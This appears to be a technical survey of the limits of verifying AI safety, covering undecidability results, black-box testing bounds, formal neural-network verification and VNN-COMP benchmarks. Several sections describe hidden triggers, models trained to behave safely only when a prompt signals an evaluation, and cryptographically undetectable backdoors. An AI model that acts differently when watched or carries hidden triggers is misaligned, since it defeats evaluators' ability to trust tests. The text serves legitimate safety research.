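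The verifier A cannot approve Panigrahy and Sharan's program G, but anyone who assumes that A is sound can prove in a few lines that G halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude from this that a system that is accurate and trusted, in their strict sense, cannot match human reasoning on every problem. A second verifier that assumed A was sound could also approve G, but it would fail on another program built from its own code. The program that defeats a verifier therefore has to contain or refer to that verifier, and a developer has little reason to deploy such a program.

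There is a stronger sense in which some safe programs cannot be proved safe. Consider a program that lists all the theorems of a standard mathematical theory and violates its specification if it ever finds a contradiction. The program is safe exactly if the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this program safe, though a stronger theory may be able to. As with G, the obstacle arises because someone designed the program to produce it.

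In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that, once n passes some threshold, a formal theory cannot prove statements of the form "this instance complies with the policy and its complexity exceeds n". Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The claim about complexity is what blocks the proof, and a verifier doesn't need to make that claim to certify compliance. If the policy is a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, for example, a verifier can confirm that a car travelling at 40 complied by comparing two numbers, however complex the recorded traffic scene is.

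Exact verification is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, every exact verifier is slow on some networks. This result does not show how common such networks are. The proof constructs networks that encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to steer an aircraft or recognise road signs may be much easier to verify. In practice, solvers settle many questions about trained networks.

If a machine with n bits of memory takes no outside input, a checker can verify it exhaustively by simulating it for 2ⁿ steps. The machine has at most 2ⁿ states, so by then it must have returned to an earlier one, and any violation would already have occurred. Counting the steps takes only about n further bits, so the checker needs roughly twice the machine's memory. Melo and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about memory when they suggest that exhaustive checking requires a much larger computer, whose own safety would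 then need checking by a larger one still. However, the checker's running time can reach 2ⁿ steps, which is infeasible even for a few hundred bits.

### Would systems that always halt solve the problem?

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide alignment for arbitrary AI systems, and propose building only systems whose architecture guarantees that they halt. Their basic case is a network with a fixed input length of L bits. A verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and use a "judge" function to decide whether each output is acceptable. They call alignment in this case "decidable, though intractable". An agent calls a model repeatedly in a loop and might never stop, so they suggest a step counter that eventually forces it into a final state. They also stress that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned.

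However, guaranteed halting does not by itself make safety decidable. Suppose a program reads a number s, runs some machine e for s steps, and then stops. It violates its specification only if e has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it is safe exactly if e never halts, so no algorithm can decide the safety of all programs of this kind. The idealised transformer encoders also finish on every input, and verifying them is still undecidable. Melo and colleagues' basic case works because the network's inputs have a fixed length. Their broader claim, that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, requires the same limit on inputs.

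With both limits in place, the question is decidable, but each further step an agent takes multiplies the work. An agent that receives L bits at each of k steps has 2ᵏᴸ possible input histories. Even 100 bits at each of 50 steps gives 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ histories. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting systems to about 2⁸⁰ states. A million computers, each checking a billion states a second, would need almost 40 years to check them all.

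Gumbau Mezquita argues that the proposal fails even if every system is finite and halts. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is a language for describing objects and the relations between them, and a structure is a set of objects with such relations.

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, a logical statement can describe a completed run as a grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other. The statement fixes the starting state, requires each row to follow from the one before, and requires the machine to halt in some row. Such a finite grid exists if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide which statements are true in all finite structures could therefore identify the machines that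 never halt. Gumbau Mezquita's undecidability result about all possible finite hardware configurations is based on this argument.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem depends on the structures having no upper limit on size. Melo and colleagues propose such a limit, so the theorem does not refute their proposal. If the hardware can have at most N bits of memory, there are finitely many configurations, and exhaustive search can in principle check them all.

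Gumbau Mezquita's other argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves, with a rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor.

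The inference fails in the paper's own example, where a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and Φ turns every program into one that can answer only on input 0. No successor is safe, so a verifier that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. It is still impossible to decide whether Φ has changed a program's safety status, but only because no algorithm can tell whether the original program was safe.

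The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a rule takes programs that harmlessly print a number e and then stop, and replaces each with the program Pₑ described above. Each original program is safe, but its successor is unsafe exactly if machine e halts, so no algorithm can predict in every case whether the successor will be safe. This example requires successors that can run without limit. If the rule only produces systems within fixed limits on size, input length and running time, a verifier can compute the successor and check it exhaustively before the system switches over. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem does not apply to a sufficiently restricted rule, though the restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

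Gumbau Mezquita's argument therefore applies to systems that may rewrite themselves with no fixed limit on size or running time. Melo and colleagues propose not to build such systems, but they concede that the time needed for verification is the remaining obstacle for their own proposal.

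## Why finite testing cannot cover every input

When a tester can send a system only a limited number of inputs, the outputs do not establish what the system does on all the others. A faster computer does not help, because it does not raise that limit. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

### One bad input among N

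Suppose a system S can receive N different inputs and its output is acceptable on all of them. A black-box verifier tests S on fewer than N inputs. Let U be a system that behaves exactly like S except on one untested input, where it violates the specification. The verifier would get the same outputs from U and reach the same verdict. If it approves S, it also approves U and is unsound. If it does not approve S, it fails to approve a safe system and is incomplete. A verifier that is both sound and complete therefore has to test all N inputs.

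Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help. S and Uⱼ give the same answers until a test reaches j, so the verifier sends both systems the same inputs up to that point.

A sound black-box verifier cannot approve any system if it tests fewer than all N possible inputs. If it approved one, someone could make that system's output unsafe on an untested input, and the verifier would still approve it. The verifier therefore has to reject every safe system, whereas sound program analysers reject some safe programs because their approximations are coarse.

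A tester who accepts some risk of error can pick k different inputs at random, which finds the single bad input with probability k/N. No other strategy can guarantee a higher probability for every possible position of the bad input, because k tests cover only k of the N positions. For the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts in the earlier example, a trillion tests would find a single bad prompt with probability about 10⁻³⁵. Common failures are much easier to find, and a long run of passes can support an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit never reaches zero.

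The argument assumes that any untested input might cause a failure. Knowledge about the system can rule this out. If a tester knows that the output is a straight-line function of a single number, testing two different inputs determines the output for every input. Nobody knows a comparable rule for a chatbot.

### When tests differ from use

One bad prompt among 10⁴⁷ may matter little if no user sends it. Failures matter more when inputs that are rare in testing are common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

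Srivastava models such cases with a hidden trigger, a condition that some inputs meet and others do not. A model with the trigger behaves like a safe model on every input that does not meet the condition. At most a share ε of the test inputs meet it, but at least a share δ of the inputs in use do. L is the difference in average harm between triggered and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator draws m test inputs at random and then estimates the average harm in use. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the tests meets the condition, and the evaluator cannot tell the model from a safe one. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is then at least

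(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

which is at least 5δL/24 when mε ≤ 1/6. Suppose that one test input in a million meets the condition, that half of the inputs in use do, and that L is 1. After 100,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 10 percentage points. An evaluator who ran no tests and guessed halfway between the two possible risks would be off by 25.

If the evaluator can choose each input after seeing earlier outputs, Srivastava's lower bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is at least 7εL/32 when mε ≤ 1/8. This bound is far weaker because it contains ε in place of δ. The proof places the triggered inputs at random so that no test is a better choice than any other, which also makes them as rare in use as in testing. In the example, the lower bound falls from 10 percentage points to about 0.00002.

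To obtain a large gap against an evaluator who chooses tests freely, Srivastava assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist. Anyone can compute such a function quickly, but only someone who holds a secret can reverse it quickly. Under this assumption, there are models for which every input in use is triggered, yet no polynomial-time black-box evaluator without the secret can distinguish them from safe models noticeably better than by guessing. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the evaluator can compute the function the model uses to recognise triggers.

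Srivastava contrasts these limits with an evaluator who has a probe, a detector that reads the model's internals and guesses whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the probe's detection rate on triggered inputs, plus its rate of correct all-clears on other inputs, minus 1. A probe that guesses at random has a γ of 0 and a perfect one has a γ of 1. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the average harm to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, from

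m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from actual use and as many from testing. The rarity of the trigger in testing no longer appears in the formula. If γ is 0.8 and both r and η are 0.05, about 62,000 inputs of each kind are enough.

The comparison is uneven, however, because this evaluator has inputs from actual use and the black-box evaluators do not. Anyone who has such inputs and can score the outputs can get the same accuracy without a probe by averaging the scores on 738 of them. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses. The proof also treats all the test inputs as evidence about harm on triggered inputs, although hardly any of them are triggered. So the theorem does not show that reading a model's internals overcomes the limits of black-box testing. Srivastava adds that the lower bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models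 have hidden triggers.

A model might also behave differently in a test because something in the input reveals that it is a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with an agent crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half of the bridges in deployment have them. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes the safe path only where it sees guardrails and takes a risky shortcut elsewhere. No test with guardrails can distinguish the two. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability, meaning that agents with different goals or norms produce the same observable behaviour throughout an evaluation.

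The theorem in the paper rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes only finitely many interaction histories.
- Agents can adapt their behaviour to signals that correlate with the evaluation.
- Some pair of agents behaves identically on every history the evaluator observes and differently on others.

Therefore, no test limited to the observed histories can distinguish the agents in that pair. The last assumption is close to the conclusion, and the proof does not need agents that recognise tests. The theorem is essentially the one-bad-input argument applied to interaction histories instead of inputs. Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility, and does not conclude that behavioural tests are uninformative.

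To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverge in equivalent contexts without the signal. Because this training was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often the pattern arises by accident.

The ability to recognise tests matters more for another of Santos-Grueiro's results. Let I be the amount of information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If both situations are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any given action differs between them by at most

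√(2I)

The model acts the same way in tests and in ordinary use if I is 0, but the difference can reach 10 percentage points if I is 0.005. This is a reason to make tests resemble ordinary use. Even a model that behaves identically in both can have failures too rare for the tests to find.

### Agarwal's threshold example

Agarwal illustrates the finite-evidence barrier with the classifier mentioned earlier, which should always output 1. It has a single weight θ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 only if its input x is greater than θ. It therefore errs on a fraction θ of inputs, and it counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05.

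Querying the classifier at x shows only whether θ is below x. A finite number of queries can therefore only narrow θ down to a gap between neighbouring queries. If the boundary of 0.05 falls inside that gap, θ could be on either side of it, so a sound verifier has to withhold approval.

This proof assumes that the verifier can only send queries, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself as input. Such a verifier can read θ, compare it with 0.05 and immediately give the right answer. It is therefore sound, complete and tractable, so the example contradicts the theorem it is meant to illustrate.

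Agarwal also calculates how much a query-only verifier has to miss. The n queries divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which has a length of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier cannot approve the aligned values in the lower half, which cover a length of at least

1 / (2(n + 1))

With nine queries, this is 0.05. However, the argument places the boundary only after the verifier has fixed its queries. A real verifier receives the specification in advance, so it knows the boundary is 0.05 and can send its single query there. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the verifier approves. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05 and the verifier rejects. It errs only by rejecting a classifier whose θ is exactly 0.05.

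In exact arithmetic, no finite number of further queries can correct this error, because some misaligned value of θ just above 0.05 would always give the same answers. On a computer, which stores numbers with limited precision, one more query can correct it. The verifier can query the next representable number above 0.05, and the output is 1 exactly when θ is at most 0.05.

Agarwal's claim that the finite-evidence barrier is independent of the computational one, and would remain even if P = NP, holds for black-box verifiers but not for white-box verifiers of ReLU networks. In the black-box case, the one-bad-input argument depends on the number of tests, not the number of computing steps. For ReLU networks, finding a counterexample to a linear specification is a problem in NP. If P = NP, an algorithm that reads the weights could therefore settle every such case in polynomial time, which would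 make it sound, complete and tractable over the full domain.

### Backdoors that a white-box verifier cannot detect

A better argument against verifiers that can read the weights comes from cryptography. A network can contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control its output by changing the input slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. With a backdoor, the company could sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

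A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. To see what this means for verification, take as the specification that no small change to an input may change the output, a property known as robustness. Suppose that honest training always produces robust networks and that every backdoored network violates robustness. For any polynomial-time verifier V, undetectability then implies

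Pr[V approves an honest network] − Pr[V approves a backdoored network] ≈ 0

If V is sound, it never approves a backdoored network, so the second probability is zero. The first must then be close to zero, so V rejects almost every honest network even though all of them are safe. This is more serious than NP-completeness, which shows only that a fast verifier fails on some networks, perhaps contrived ones. Here the verifier would fail on the networks that training typically produces. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call undetectable backdoors a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness.

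Whether the argument applies to white-box verifiers depends on which networks can have such backdoors and whether their honest counterparts are safe. After the 2022 results, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proved that such backdoors can be planted in networks that the developer obfuscates, or makes unreadable, before release. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that they can also be planted in a class of deep networks.

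| Source | Verifier's access | Networks | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Black-box | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | White-box | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | White-box | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard |
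| Kalavasis and colleagues | White-box | Any network, obfuscated after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | White-box | Deep networks with a random first layer and two other constraints | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the secrecy of the key |

One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and cryptographers use them to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Researchers have studied the assumptions behind all three at length but have not proved them.

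The black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every training procedure, including any that produces robust networks. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. Testers miss the failure in the one-bad-input argument because it is rare, but here they cannot find one even though a failure lies close to every input.

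Their white-box results require the honest networks to be robust, which nobody has shown. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, for the lattice-based backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides. The same search must work on honest networks, since otherwise it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. The honest networks are therefore unsafe too, and a sound verifier correctly rejects them.

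Kalavasis and colleagues come closest to supplying everything the argument needs. Their theorem allows any training method, so the honest network can be a robust one. If it remains robust after obfuscation, no sound polynomial-time verifier that sees only the obfuscated weights can approve such networks with more than negligible probability. But Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues object that such obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem also does not rule out checking the network before obfuscation.

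Bogdanov and colleagues consider networks that are closer to ordinary ones. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. For any input, someone with the backdoor key can find a different input with almost the same output. The distributions of honest and backdoored networks are so similar that even an algorithm with unlimited time has an advantage of at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, in telling them apart.

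This stronger form of undetectability makes the result less relevant to the choice between safe and unsafe networks. Given unlimited time, an exhaustive search could find every pair of inputs with nearly equal outputs, so it would distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones if the honest ones had no such pairs. Honest networks must therefore nearly always contain them too, as Bogdanov and colleagues confirm. A verifier whose specification forbids such pairs could reject the whole class. But every efficient search for the pairs fails without the key, so a verifier that searches the weights for a counterexample and approves when it finds none would be wrong about these networks almost every time.

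All these backdoors require control over the weights or over the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only mislabel some of the training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a training procedure which installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has learned that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for any efficient defender to learn is therefore also too hard for this attacker to install.

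Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded or failed together as the number of examples grew. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance. The theorem does not provide a verifier, however, because it is about reconstructing the rule and assumes the defender already has examples labelled as triggering or harmless. An auditor who has only the weights may not know whether there is a rule to reconstruct.

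Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that do not require detecting the backdoor. A client can add random noise to each input and average the outputs, which cancels the effect of input changes well below a chosen size. This fails if the attacker can make larger changes unnoticed, and too much noise makes the network less accurate. Further training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can build any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

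Alternatively, the client can require a proof that the developer ran an agreed training procedure with genuinely random numbers. Producing this proof takes the developer considerably more resources than training alone, and the approach works only if the client can specify the procedure in advance. Undetectability does not rule out this approach, because the proof would give the verifier an assurance that is missing in the white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues. In those theorems, the verifier may see the network, the training data and even the random numbers, but has no assurance that the developer drew those numbers honestly.

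## How formal verification of neural networks works and how far it scales

Formal verifiers compute bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to prove a claim, the verifier can split the problem into cases and try again. A network with two neurons can show how both steps work.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

Let the input x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the output be

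y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim to prove is that y is at most 1. It is true, because y is the distance of x from zero.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes a range for each value in turn. Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too high to prove the claim. An output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, which this method cannot rule out, as in the x − x example.

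Linear bound propagation keeps track of the dependence by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of the ReLU then lies on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For both neurons in the example, l is −1 and u is 1, which gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

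ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The two right-hand sides add up to exactly 1, because x cancels. This proves the claim.

For the lower limit, the verifier can choose any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, because all such lines stay on or below ReLU(z). With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the result is y ≥ x, which shows only that y is at least −1. With the same slope for both, x cancels again and the result is y ≥ 0, the best possible lower limit. The best slopes depend on the rest of the network, so modern tools search for them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, does this by gradient ascent, improving the slopes in small steps. The α in the tool's name refers to this search.

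Many other tools use zonotopes, which describe every value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms that range from −1 to 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains the procedure layer by layer. Linear layers need no approximation, and a nonlinear step becomes a linear function plus an interval for the error. In the example,

ReLU(x) = x/2 + ¼ + ¼e₁

ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + ¼ + ¼e₂

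where e₁ and e₂ are noise terms. The sum is ½ + ¼e₁ + ¼e₂, which lies between 0 and 1, so the zonotope gives both limits exactly. But each approximated neuron adds a noise term, and a large network soon has very many. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), tools therefore remove some of the terms along the way to stay fast.

### Splitting the problem into cases

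A ReLU is stable if its input cannot change sign within the region. It then either passes its input through or returns zero, so it needs no approximation. Otherwise it is undecided. Both neurons in the example are undecided, but splitting the region by the sign of x makes them stable. If x is at least 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x. If x is at most 0, then y = −x. In each half, plain intervals are now enough to prove that y is at most 1.

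k undecided neurons can require 2ᵏ cases. The example has two undecided neurons but needs two cases instead of four, because one neuron is on whenever the other is off. Practical solvers depend heavily on finding such shortcuts.

One family of exact solvers uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let a stand for ReLU(x), and let d be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For x between −1 and 1, the constraints are

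a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ d, a ≤ x + 1 − d

If d is 1, the constraints force a to equal x, and if d is 0, they force a to be 0. The solver searches over the possible values of every such d. If d could take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints would let a go as high as (x + 1)/2, which is the upper line from before. So the linear bounds come from dropping the exact problem's requirement that d be a whole number.

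Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers such as Reluplex combine a logical search over cases with a separate procedure for the linear constraints. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, also records each combination of on and off neurons that it finds to be impossible, and skips every other case that contains it.

Branch and bound combines splitting with bound propagation. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it splits the region, either on an undecided neuron or on the range of an input, and computes new bounds for each part. It discards each part where the bounds prove the claim and keeps splitting the rest. For ReLU networks this eventually gives an exact answer, because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive.

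The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that let the tool use the result of a split without solving an optimisation problem from scratch. In the branch where x ≥ 0, adding βx to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, because βx is never negative there. For example, −x can be as large as 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Adding βx with β = 1 lowers this bound to −x + x = 0, which shows that ReLU(−x) is zero throughout the branch. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a similar use of multipliers for zonotopes with added linear constraints. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit such calculations because they can handle many branches at once.

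Tools can also use more computation on some layers than on others. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which uses mixed-integer programming for the first few layers, linear programming for the next few, and zonotopes for the rest. If the result is inconclusive, RefineZono passes the limits it has computed to an exact solver. Tighter limits show more neurons to be stable, so the exact solver has fewer cases to check.

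Branch and bound with a time limit lies between exact methods, which are slow in the worst case, and bound propagation, which is incomplete. It stays sound but returns "unknown" when time runs out, so a longer limit makes it more complete.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear bounds happened to be exact for the two-neuron network, but on other networks even the best possible linear bounds fail. The smallest convex set that contains the graph of an undecided ReLU is a triangle. Its lower edges follow the ReLU, and its upper edge is the line that joins the endpoints. A convex method that treats each neuron separately cannot give tighter bounds than this triangle. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

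The logic-puzzle networks described earlier run into this barrier. In the network for the unsolvable four-clause puzzle, only the fraction checks, x − ReLU(2x − 1), rule out the forbidden output at the input (½, ½). Over the full range of x, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so at x = ½ the triangle allows ReLU(2x − 1) to be anything from 0 to ½, although its true value is 0. A value of ½ would make the fraction check 0. The relaxed network can therefore produce the forbidden output, and the verifier cannot approve the original network even though it is safe.

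Splitting each input at ½ solves the problem in four cases. For example, if a and b are both at least ½, the fraction checks equal 1 − a and 1 − b. These are both zero only if a and b are both 1, which violates the clause "not a or not b". For a puzzle with n variables, this approach can take 2ⁿ cases.

A verifier can also get past the barrier by describing several neurons together. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* mentions zonotope methods that do this for the neurons in a layer. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values. Both approaches tighten the bounds but require more computation.

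SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, gives an idea of how much these refinements matter. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. These totals overstate the gap, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed properties that simple bound propagation could prove. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

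### Agarwal's experiment

Agarwal tested interval bound propagation on a trained network with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLUs and one output. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal tried ten nested boxes within this safe region, covering from 4 to 100 per cent of its area. The method certified the boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the area and was inconclusive on the larger ones. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

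This may not be a loss of completeness, although Agarwal presents it as one that confirms the trilemma. Failing to approve a network shows incompleteness only if the network meets the specification, and Agarwal does not show that this one does. The network was right on 95 per cent of a grid of test points, and some of the errors may lie in the safe region. If even one does, the property is false for the full region and no sound verifier could approve it.

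An exact check could have settled the matter. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most

1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529

pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value within the safe region occurs at a corner of some piece, and a computer can check all the corners almost instantly. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, the number of pieces grows only with the square of the number of neurons, so exact verification of such networks is tractable. At most, then, the experiment shows that interval bounds are loose on this network. It provides no evidence that a sound and fast verifier has to be incomplete here.

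### How much of the domain a proof covers

Agarwal's verifier had to cover a quarter of a two-dimensional input space, if each input runs from 0 to 1. Most proofs about image classifiers cover far less, because they only allow each pixel value of one photograph to change by at most ε. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. With ε = 1/255, each value can range over at most 2/255 of its full scale, so the proof covers a share of the possible images no larger than

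(2/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸

Almost all possible images are visual noise, so this fraction understates the value of the proof. The methods can be applied to larger regions, but the bounds become looser and more neurons become undecided as the region grows. If a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can often cover the whole domain. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 consists of networks meant to guarantee the safety of a control system, such as one that steers a vehicle. The proofs must hold for every state within fixed limits, but each state is only two to six numbers. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six.

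*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses global robustness in larger networks, meaning robustness to small changes in any input rather than in one chosen image.

### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP 2026

The ACAS Xu networks, which tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have been a standard test since Katz and colleagues used them to evaluate Reluplex in 2017. There are 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Ten safety properties yield 186 verification problems, since four properties apply to every network and the other six apply to one network each. In the 2017 experiments, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

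In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. The tools must therefore have ruled out nearly all of each network's 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns without checking each one.

The small number of inputs helps because a verifier can split the range of each of the five inputs in half and get only 32 smaller boxes, in which many more neurons are stable. Doing the same for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so for images verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

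The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had eleven teams with 13 tools, and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Each tool ran on one rented machine, usually with a single GPU, and the time limits averaged 141 seconds per problem.

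α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 93.8 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. PyRAT followed with 2,679, and SuperSimple solved 1,551. The results of α,β-CROWN on seven benchmarks show how little the number of parameters, meaning the network's stored numbers, reveals about difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Total |
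|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 s | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 200 |
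| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The number of neurons that the allowed input changes leave undecided is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network in the competition, with almost two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Some of these properties allow changes to just one pixel. The ReluSplitter benchmark replaces a network with an equivalent one that has more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 of its problems, but PyRAT solved only 94.

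The logic-puzzle benchmark uses random puzzles with up to 100 variables and essentially the same construction that is used to prove exact verification NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles within the time limit, which is possible because random puzzles of that size can be far easier than the worst case.

The overall figure of 93.8 per cent is a poor guide to how often verification would succeed on a network chosen without regard to the tools. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the problems, and without them α,β-CROWN's share falls to 90.9 per cent. The participants also vote on which benchmarks count, and whoever proposes a benchmark has to fit all its problems into six hours. Some proposers, however, removed the easiest cases.

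No tool proved any of the 45 properties in a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them and left the other nine unresolved.

### The price of training for verification

Developers can make verification easier by training a network for it. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs during training and penalises the network if they allow a wrong label. The method behind the hardest image classifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, MTL-IBP, combines two penalties:

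loss = (1 − w) × (loss on an attacked image) + w × (loss that interval bounds allow)

An attacked image is one that a search algorithm has altered to mislead the network. The weight w, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly training favours networks that are easy to verify.

Kaulen trained six classifiers in this way and reported the results in the competition paper. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proves that changing each pixel value by up to ε cannot alter the label.

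| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
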